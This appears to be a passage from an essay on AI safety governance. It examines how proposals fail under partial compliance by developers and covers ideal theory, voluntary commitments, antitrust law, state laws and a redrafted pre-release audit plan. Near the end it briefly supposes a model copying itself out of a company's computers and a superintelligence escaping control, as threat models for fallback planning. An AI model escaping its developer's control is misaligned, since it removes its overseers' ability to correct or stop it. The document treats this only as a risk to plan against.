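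Karnofsky, who has a stake in the question, accepts that the world would be better if hardly anybody helped AI companies advance. But he argues that most people doing this work do not believe in the danger or do not care about it, so they would continue even if everyone who was worried stayed away. In his view, a careful company could avoid speeding up the race much by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already had. Meanwhile, it could pay for alignment research and develop safety practices for others to copy.

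This is a better defence of keeping up with the leaders than of trying to get several months ahead of them. A company could hide a long lead by keeping its best models private, but it would still need faster research to gain that lead, and rivals might suspect what it was doing. Plan C avoids part of the objection because it is advice for whichever company already leads. An auditor should check whether a plan explains how to use an existing lead or urges a company to gain one.

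The objection about power is harder to answer. A company that controlled the most capable AI and stopped everyone else from building a rival would face few checks on what it did next. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap mentions taking over the world as a possible form of sabotage against competitors. A national project would give similar power to a government, which is partly why Barnett and Scher rate it high for lock-in. They add that many developers would not rule out a seizure of power, because an ambitious group could still use methods such as extortion.

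One response is to deliberately spread power among developers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario Greenblatt co-wrote, describes a version of Plan A in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries would reach comparable capability, and frontier training centres would publish their research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had added under it, for example with a kill switch.

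A commenter on the announcement objected that researchers who shared their work freely might discover an algorithm efficient enough to build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The openness that prevents one developer from dominating could then help a defector outside the agreement. The scenario's protection against concentrated power also depends on the United States and China cooperating for years. Leader-based plans are designed to avoid relying on such compliance, and Plan C requires only one willing company.

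## When assuming full compliance is a fault and when it is not

Finding that a proposal works only if every developer complies does not prove that its author made a mistake. A campaigner who says that nobody should build superintelligence yet is making a claim about what developers ought to do. An analyst who says that a plan will cut the risk of catastrophe to 5% is predicting what will happen. If three companies ignore the plan and start building superintelligence, the analyst's prediction was wrong, but the campaigner may still be right that they shouldn't build it.

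### Standards that people will not meet

*Utopophobia* (Estlund 2014) defends theories of justice that set standards people will probably never meet. Estlund grants that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but points out that an unlikely action may still be possible. For example, he is extremely unlikely to dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, though he could easily do it. If someone objects that people will never do what a theory requires, he first replies that he never said they would.

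Strong motives do not change this. Estlund imagines Bill, a selfish man who can't bring himself to take out his rubbish. Bill is able to do it, so his selfishness does not excuse him, and it would not excuse him even if every other person were just as selfish. A chief executive who says a company "can't" slow down is often in Bill's position. The company could slow down, but it would lose customers and annoy its investors. Estlund does allow, for the sake of argument, that a standard may demand too much sacrifice, but that is a different objection from saying that nobody will meet it.

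Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, accepts all this but thinks it settles less than it seems to, because politics involves many agents. He builds on a well-known case in which Professor Procrastinate is asked to review a paper. The professor ought to accept and finish on time, and procrastination is no excuse for failing to. But because the professor will finish very late, an assistant who answers the professor's invitations should decline this one. Enoch therefore asks whose noncompliance is in question and whose action is being judged.

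A developer that has a duty to test its models still has that duty if it predicts that it will skip the tests, but a legislature deciding how to regulate the developer has to take that prediction into account. Like the professor, a company that knows it would break a promise to pause may do better not to make one, but it still ought to make the promise and keep it.

### Whether reformers need an ideal

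Rawls thought that reformers need a picture of a just society to aim at. May explains that the philosopher A. John Simmons defends this view by arguing that the reform with the best immediate results may lead to a dead end.

Suppose a government can either let AI companies hire their own auditors from next month or spend three years setting up a public inspectorate. Letting companies hire auditors would do more good this year. But if companies then cited those auditors as proof that no law was needed, they could delay the inspectorate by a decade. Someone who had already worked out that safety requires independent inspection would be more likely to notice this risk.

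The economist Amartya Sen thinks reformers don't need to know what the ideal is, just as nobody needs to know which mountain is the highest in the world to find out whether Kanchenjunga is higher than Mont Blanc. In the version of Sen's objection that Wiens summarises in *An Internal Problem for Ideal Theory*, knowing the ideal is also not enough. A government with a limited budget could not decide whether to inspect data centres or protect hospitals from cyberattacks just from a description of a world in which every AI developer is careful.

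May has doubts about Simmons's argument too. People who compare real options can also look ahead, so only a very short-sighted comparison would lead them into a dead end. Even if they need a distant goal, it could be a reasonably just society whose institutions allow for human weakness. This seems right for AI safety. An inspectorate that still worked when a few companies cheated would be as good a goal as one that nobody ever tried to cheat, and designing it would be more useful.

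May's own reason for settling the rules for compliers first is accountability rather than goals. When one party breaks the rules, the others are allowed to respond in ways that would normally be wrong, so they need to know what counts as a violation. If AI companies want to exclude a rival from a research-sharing scheme because it skipped a test, they must first have agreed what the test was and who had to run it.

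*Making Sense of Full Compliance* (Moen, 2022) describes another use of the assumption, which is to determine each person's fair share. If five equally rich developers have to raise $100 million to secure essential software, each one's share is $20 million. We can calculate that share by imagining that all five pay, without predicting that they will.

Moen does not think the same model can serve as a target, because people find ways around the rules meant to bring it about. Enforcement can help: in some experiments with a common fund, contributions dwindled over repeated rounds but rose almost to the maximum when players could punish those who gave little. It can also backfire. Boston's fire commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year because of firefighters who often called in sick on Mondays and Fridays. Ten times as many then called in sick on Christmas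 Day and New Year's Eve as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses in response, and over the following year their sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431.

Moen also cites David Schmidtz's remark that choosing a principle means choosing a compliance problem. Someone who proposes a limit on how well AI models can predict text also chooses the problem of companies making their models seem worse at this than they are.

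An author should still work out what would happen if everybody complied because, as Kugelberg and Stemplowska argue, everybody might. Doing so can expose bad advice, such as telling every careful company to race for the lead, when they cannot all have it.

### How a step towards the ideal can make things worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the *theorem of the second best*. It concerns an economy in which several conditions must all hold for the best possible outcome. If something prevents one of them from holding, it is generally no longer best to satisfy the others, even if that is still possible.

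Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate the idea with two pills. Pill A cures a pain but causes nausea worse than the pain, and pill B prevents the nausea. The best treatment is both pills. If the pharmacy has run out of pill B, taking pill A alone follows half of the ideal treatment but leaves the patient worse off than taking nothing.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that in the ideal case developer A publishes its research and developer B uses strong safeguards. The table gives invented numbers for the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

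| | B has no safeguards | B has strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its research secret | 10% | 4% |
| A publishes its research | 15% | 2% |

The risk is lowest when both A and B comply. But if A publishes its research while B has no safeguards, the risk rises from 10% to 15% even though one more condition of the ideal is met, because B uses the research to build more capable models without protecting them.

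The ideal still gives the best result in this example, a risk of 2%, but the order of the steps matters. If B adopts safeguards first, the risk falls to 4%, and A can then publish and bring it down to 2%. Estlund makes a similar point about a surgeon, who ought to cut a patient open and sew the wound up afterwards, but should not make the cut if no one will sew up the wound. Likewise, "developers should publish their research and use strong safeguards" does not imply that A should publish today.

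The simplest form of rule consequentialism has the same weakness. This moral theory tells people to follow whichever rules would have the best consequences if everyone followed them. Critics object that such rules may be disastrous when some people break them (the *ideal world objection*). For example, a rule against ever using force would prevent war if everyone obeyed it, but if a small gang broke it, they could rule everyone else.

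Defenders can modify the theory to choose the rules that would do best if, say, 90% of people accepted them. This version allows for some gangs, but it would not help much with a danger that any one of five AI developers could cause, because a single holdout lowers compliance to 80%. Which developer holds out may matter more than the percentage.

A test that assumes full compliance also cannot choose between rules that differ only in how they respond to violations. If everyone obeys "never use force", or everyone obeys "never use force except to stop an attacker", nobody attacks anybody, so the results are the same. Similarly, a limit on training looks no better under full compliance if its author adds that chip makers must stop supplying anyone who exceeds it. The addition matters only when somebody cheats, so an author who assumes full compliance throughout has no reason to include it.

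Rawls rejected consequentialism, but he too compared principles on the assumption "that they will be complied with by everyone" (quoted in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*). Kugelberg and Stemplowska warn that even consequentialists, who can always aim to maximize well-being, have to check whether a particular way of increasing it works under partial compliance.

### What a careful developer owes

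When some developers refuse to do their part, the others must decide whether to do more than theirs. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a case from the philosopher Peter Singer in which ten children are drowning in a pond while ten adults stand on the shore. Each adult ought to save one child, and any of them could save all ten, but nine walk away.

The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks that duties to help others belong primarily to the whole group of people who can help. Each person owes only the share they would have if everybody complied, because it would be unfair to make them do more when others fail to do their share. Applied strictly, this would require the last adult to save only one child. Murphy accepts that the principle may not apply to some emergencies of this kind, but would apply it to repeated ones.

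On the opposing view, the last adult must save all ten, as long as the burden is reasonable. It makes no difference whether the other nine walked away or a fallen tree blocked their path. In a similar example from Enoch, a child is drowning in a swimming pool, and you know that the lifeguard will not jump in. If you can safely save the child, you should, and it would be odd to ask first whether the lifeguard was breaking a duty.

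Kugelberg and Stemplowska also see a problem with fixing everyone's share at the start. Suppose one adult quickly saves all ten children. The other nine can hardly still owe a rescue each, since nobody is left to save. If a person's duty can shrink because others have done more, it is hard to see why it could never grow because others have done less.

Suppose three of the five developers in the software fund example refuse to pay. On Murphy's view, the remaining two still owe $20 million each, so the fund receives $40 million. If they must also cover the missing shares, they owe $50 million each, unless that is more than they can reasonably bear. The difference could decide whether the fund works if it achieves little until it reaches $100 million.

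Murphy's limit applies to the duty to help others, not to the duty to avoid harming them, which each person has individually rather than as a share of a collective duty. A careful developer must therefore make its own models safe on either view, and it may not test them less thoroughly on the grounds that its rivals do not test theirs.

A pause in training fits neither view well. A company that stops for five years does not make up for four rivals that each refuse to stop for one year. If it must take up the slack, it has to do so in another way, such as paying for defences, giving away its safety methods or helping governments inspect the companies that continue training.

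The case for taking up the slack seems stronger when many lives are at stake and the careful developer is rich. People in danger need help just as much when somebody else's negligence caused the danger. But Enoch allows that it can matter whether helping encourages more negligence. If one company always paid to repair the damage its careless rivals caused, they would have less reason to change. The company could pay for urgent repairs and campaign for a law that made the others reimburse it, since those who fail to comply may owe compensation.

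An auditor cannot use any of this to predict what the company will do. A plan still assumes compliance if it relies on careful developers to pay the larger sum of $50 million each because they ought to.

### "If we stop, someone worse will lead"

A developer may agree that everyone should stop and still argue that it should continue. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its commitment to pause. The argument has four premises:

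1. If we stop, another developer will take our place.
2. That developer will be less careful than we are.
3. The risk depends heavily on how careful the leading developer is.
4. By continuing, we do not add more risk than our care removes.

The argument has some merit. If Enoch is right, a developer should treat its rivals' expected conduct like any other fact about its circumstances, as the swimmer does with the lifeguard's. The earlier calculations also showed that, in some races, a careful leader raises the total risk by slowing down.

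But every developer can use this argument. Suppose A is more careful than B, and B is more careful than C. A can truthfully say that B and C would be worse, and B can truthfully say that C would be worse. C would be wrong to say this about either of them, but very likely believes it. Each developer that continues also makes the argument's first premise true for the others. All three may then keep racing even though each would prefer that they all stopped.

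For each of the three chief executives, the "someone worse" is one of the other two. Enoch points out that an individual can also belong to a group with duties of its own, and the group can't excuse itself from those duties by saying "we're not going to." The argument may therefore excuse a developer from stopping alone, but not from trying to arrange for everyone to stop together. A developer that relies on the argument while lobbying against every workable agreement is helping to keep the argument's first premise true.

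To judge a particular case, an auditor needs evidence for each premise, including how long the developer would stop and how far behind its rivals are. OpenAI paused in September and was still in the leading group in December, so the first premise is weak for short pauses, though it is much stronger for a permanent one.

The second premise requires a comparison with the developer that would take over, which may not be the most reckless one in the industry. The scores of 34% for Anthropic's written framework and 33% for OpenAI's do not show that either company would be a much safer leader than the other. A large gap in independent tests of the companies' models would be better evidence, especially if it appeared in several kinds of test. A company's own opinion of how careful it is should count for very little.

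The third premise is plausible if the first very powerful AI determines the outcome. But if any developer could cause the catastrophe, the argument fails unless the company's departure makes the others more dangerous.

Evidence on the fourth premise is the hardest to get. It would help to know whether rivals released models sooner, spent more or tested less in response to the company's earlier models, whether they learned from its published methods, and where its researchers would go if it stopped. If most of them would join its closest rival, stopping might speed that rival up.

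A developer that takes the argument seriously should be able to say what would prove it wrong. For example, the developer could announce that it would stop relying on the argument once its nearest rival passed the same independent tests. Without such a condition, the argument would justify continuing no matter what happened.

### A rule for sorting

Full compliance is acceptable as a stated target, but it is a fault to assume it without saying so when making a prediction or advising someone to act alone.

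The call for a ban on superintelligence can assume full compliance because it sets a target. It states what its supporters want everyone to do, and they are not wrong to want it just because some developers may refuse. A calculation of each developer's fair share can also assume full compliance.

A prediction that depends on full compliance needs to state that condition. "If every developer adopts this safeguard, the yearly risk will be 5%" may be accurate, but "This safeguard will reduce the yearly risk to 5%" is faulty if the figure depends on every developer adopting it. Anyone who quotes Paul Christiano's tenfold reduction in risk without mentioning the international coordination it assumes makes the same mistake.

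Advice to act alone needs the same care. In the two-developer example, "A should publish its research" is bad advice while B has no safeguards, even though A would publish in the ideal case. Estlund, who defends standards of justice that people will probably never meet, agrees that a plan is unsound if it rests on false beliefs about what other people will do.

Many proposals contain a target, a prediction and advice, so an auditor has to apply the rule to each separately. Altman and Brockman may be right that every frontier lab should accept shared limits on AI. But that is not evidence that people will stay in control, and it does not settle what a lab should do if its nearest rival refuses.

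## How to repair a proposal for partial compliance

Authors can often repair a proposal that fails when some developers ignore it. They should start with changes that need little help from anyone else, and turn to clubs and laws only if those changes are not enough. Each additional party the proposal relies on may refuse to cooperate.

### Lower the cost of complying

A safeguard that puts no burden on developers can spread without an agreement, so a repair should start by trying to reduce the alignment tax. One way is to share the work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests that developers could build standard safety tests together and pool computing power to run them, which would also help smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's public models.

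If a safeguard is still expensive, developers can be rewarded for using it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests rewarding developers that prepare well for emergencies with government contracts, access to public computing power or lighter regulation. The same rewards could encourage developers to adopt a safeguard. In an earlier example, a company refused a measure that would cost it $2 billion and that it valued at $500 million. If adopting the measure also earned the company a contract worth more than $1.5 billion in profit, it would gain by accepting. The world would still benefit overall, since the measure was worth $10 billion to everyone.

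Rewards influence only the developers that want them, and Moonshot probably doesn't want American government contracts. Rewards can also favour appearances. For example, Amodei relies on job candidates to tell rival developers which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead rivals about what attracts staff.

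### Write the commitment as a conditional

Some companies will not take on a large burden alone but might if their rivals did too. Felstead reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". That wording leaves open whether Anthropic would still do so if one developer refused, and who would do the verifying.

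A better version of the proposal names the rivals and states what the developer will do if all, most or few of them comply. It should rely on evidence that the developer can get, unlike the clauses in Anthropic's policy that depend on rivals' secret safeguards. It also needs a rule for missing evidence, because if a rival's silence counts as refusal, secretive rivals can lead everyone to weaken their safeguards without having done anything wrong.

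Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file if-then plans with a public authority. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would then do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Mengesha argues that even partial participation helps, because participants become less uncertain about how the others will respond.

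Conditional plans reduce managers' freedom, and Mengesha expects companies to resist them because vagueness is useful in bargaining with regulators and competitors. A company might also file a plan that it cannot or will not carry out. One remedy is a bond that the company loses if it fails to act when the plan's trigger is met. The bond has to be large relative to the cost of acting, since a company would not accept a delay that cost it $200 million to avoid losing $50 million.

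### When voluntary commitments raise safety

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds commitments to the race model in which developers imitate successful strategies. Two developers compete over about 100 rounds, and as before, skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Before the race, each may offer to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both accept. If a developer accepts and then cheats, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. A rival that punishes also slows itself. A developer that openly refuses to commit goes unpunished.

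The model has five strategies. Some developers always play safe without committing, and others race and refuse to commit. Among those that commit, some cheat, some keep their word but never punish cheaters, and some keep their word and punish them.

Commitments helped when a developer that won by skipping safety had a 33% to 78% chance of causing a disaster. In that range, without commitments, imitation leads developers to skip safety even though this leaves them worse off. In the lower part of the range, the most successful developers kept their commitments and punished those that broke theirs. They played safe only with partners that had also committed, so a developer that refused to commit gained no speed advantage over them. However, some cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

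In the model, skipping safety is better for the group when the risk is below 33%, because the extra speed outweighs it. Punishing every unsafe developer therefore restrained developers too much when the punishment was effective and easy to impose, whether it came from a rival or an institution. Voluntary commitments avoided this problem because developers that wanted to take the risk could refuse to sign. Halving the institution's penalty also reduced the over-restraint, but it deterred fewer developers when the risk was high enough to justify enforcing safety.

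This idea of over-restraint is hard to accept for catastrophic risks. Han and colleagues count only the developers' gains and losses, so accepting a 30% chance of disaster can be worthwhile. If the disaster also harmed the public, the freedom to refuse a commitment would let developers endanger others for their own gain. Each race also has only two developers. With five, one refusal could lead the other four to drop their precautions. A commitment that covers several developers should therefore not lapse at the first refusal.

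### Set a participation threshold or form a club

A promise can also be written to take effect only when enough developers have signed it. In the five-developer example, each can cut its own risk of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 1%. Suppose each considers this worthwhile only if its own cut reduces the total risk by at least 13 percentage points.

| Developers already complying | Reduction in total risk if one more complies |
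|---|---|
| None | 7.8 points |
| One | 9.6 points |
| Two | 11.9 points |
| Three | 14.7 points |
| Four | 18.3 points |

No developer would comply first. But if the promise takes effect only when three developers sign, together they reduce the risk by 29.3 points, which makes signing worthwhile for each of them. The other two then have a reason to join on their own. With a threshold of two, the plan would stop at two developers, because the third would see a reduction of only 11.9 points. With a threshold of five, any one developer could block the plan.

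Real agreements are often harder to sustain, because members are tempted to leave and let the others do the work. Scott Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In a 1994 model of environmental treaties, he found that when cooperation would bring the largest gains, a self-enforcing treaty either attracted few countries or achieved little.

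Trade restrictions can change this. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only once at least 11 parties that together used two-thirds of those chemicals had ratified it. Members then had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar "climate club" whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, no large coalition was stable without a penalty, but a small tariff could make one stable.

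An AI club could offer its members chips, cloud computing, government contracts or early warnings about attacks. It would work best against a developer that needed those things and could not get them elsewhere. A developer with enough chips of its own could ignore the club, and so could people who had already downloaded that developer's open-weight models. Excluding a developer would also cost members money, since a chip maker that refuses to supply it loses the sale. If the members were companies rather than governments, shutting out a competitor could look like an illegal boycott.

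### Make compliance checkable

Conditional promises and clubs both require somebody to check who is complying. The author should replace "strong security" with a claim an outsider can test, such as "no single employee can copy the model's weights". The proposal should also name the tester and let that tester decide which models the rule covers, because xAI, OpenAI and Google each decided this in their own favour when critics accused them of breaking their frameworks.

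*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with the same ongoing access as employees. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work among a bank's staff in the same way. According to Amodei, Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors and had begun working with evaluators by November.

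Embedded evaluators see commercial secrets, which gives companies a reason to limit their access. They may also be reluctant to criticise a company that can send them away. They cannot inspect a developer that never invites them in, although its refusal is useful evidence for anyone deciding whether a condition has been met. Chip tracking could reveal large training runs without a developer's consent, but only governments could require it.

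### What antitrust law allows

American companies that want to coordinate must also obey the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits against the harms, an approach called the *rule of reason*. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever the motive, and a joint pause could count as limiting output.

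Felstead assesses four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if one model fails a test for dangerous abilities, every developer of similar models pauses.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Contract | The companies agree with one another to pause | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company separately promises an auditor that it will pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a contract |
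| Legal requirement | The law tells them to pause | None |

Features such as firm commitments, verification and penalties make a pause likely to hold, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists under antitrust law. Safety may be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a case in which the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Joint testing and sharing incident reports are much less likely to cause antitrust problems.

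Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, but the response has been mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Law360's headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reflects the same suspicion that the companies want protection from competitors.

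Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. The Department of Justice and the FTC are already updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) also wants Congress to amend a law on joint research so courts could apply the rule of reason to temporary pauses tied to a specific danger.

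Guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the one over the alleged agreement to slow AI down. But Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation. Altman has said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Any measure that slows development should rely on individual commitments or legal requirements rather than contracts between rivals.

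### Make it law

A law can bind companies that would not comply voluntarily, and several American states have passed one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

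New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks. It gives them only 72 hours to report incidents, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

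These penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the fines do. California's law also leaves each company to write its own framework, which the company can weaken if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

A start-up with a dangerous model but little revenue avoids the heaviest duties. Any American state would struggle to enforce its laws against Moonshot and Zhipu, especially once people have downloaded their models. The computing threshold could also become outdated. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a new developer might reach the frontier without coming under California's law.

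Legislation is also slow. In June 2026, Amodei worried that policymakers' early steps were at least a year behind AI's progress. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks that liability alone is not enough. Liability also deters small start-ups least, because they have the least to lose.

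### Add a fallback

All these repairs could fail together if a developer outside the law's reach released a dangerous open-weight model. A fallback should therefore depend on different organizations, such as companies that maintain essential software or laboratories that make synthetic DNA.

Mengesha thinks company frameworks concentrate on prevention and leave people to work out a joint response during a crisis. Suppose a model copies itself out of a company's computers but cannot yet improve itself. A good fallback would settle in advance which cloud companies the developer must call, who has authority to shut the copies down, and how soon the developer must warn its rivals. Regular exercises would show whether the staff could carry out the plan.

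A fallback costs money even if nobody ever needs it, and having one may make people less careful about prevention. Some dangers may have no fallback. A proposal for preventing a superintelligence from escaping should state that nobody knows how to recover from an escape.

### A proposal rewritten

If one developer ignores the advice that "developers should delay release until an independent audit is passed", a dangerous model can still reach the public. The advice also doesn't specify who counts as a developer, what the audit covers, who decides whether a model passes, or whether a company may use the model internally while it waits.

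The six companies that signed the White House Accord are the obvious ones to name, because they have already agreed to hire external auditors. The next task is to reduce how long an audit delays release. Suppose an audit takes 30 days and the nearest rival, which skips audits, is 21 days behind. A company that starts its audit after training would release its model nine days after the rival. If the auditor starts during training and needs only ten days afterwards, the company stays 11 days ahead.

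The rewritten proposal could read:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each hire an auditor, which starts work while a model is still in training.
2. An audit is necessary if the model beats the company's last audited model on set tests of hacking, biology or AI research. The auditor runs these tests.
3. Until the model passes, the company does not release it, and uses it internally only for safety testing.
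4. On release day, the auditor publishes the exact version of the model, the tests it ran, the access it had and its verdict. A release without this statement counts as unaudited.
5. If all six companies have complied for the past six months, each waits as long as its audit takes. If four or five have, a company whose audit is unfinished after 30 days may offer the model to vetted users. If three or fewer have, it may offer the model to the public after 30 days, with safeguards and without publishing the weights.
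6. Whatever its rivals do, a company does not release a model if the auditor finds that it could help someone make a biological weapon or might escape human control.
7. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, tests any unaudited open-weight model within two weeks of its release. CAISI and the auditors privately warn the organisations that would have to defend against any dangerous abilities they find.

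The fourth clause lets each company see whether its rivals are complying without learning their secrets, though it would not reveal a rival that broke the third clause by using an unaudited model internally. The fifth keeps everyone's precautions from depending on the least careful company.

One company's failed audit would not stop another's release, which avoids the main antitrust problem with Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor. But the fifth clause still links each company's releases to its rivals' conduct. The companies should therefore adopt the policy separately, after asking the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which would indicate whether the department was likely to challenge the plan. A law would be safer. Illinois could require an audit before every major release instead of every year, although that would still leave out small and foreign developers.

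If SpaceX dropped out, the other five companies would keep auditing their models and would still be banned from releasing the most dangerous ones. A company that audited only its best-known model would soon have unaudited releases on its record. The plan would not stop Moonshot from releasing a comparable open-weight model 93 days after the leader, but defenders could have had about three months' warning.

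The author also has to narrow the conclusion. The original advice suggested that no dangerous model would reach the public unchecked, which would require every developer to comply. The new version supports claims only about the six companies' releases and the warning defenders would get. If any developer could lose control of a model before releasing it, the audits would reduce the risk only from these six.
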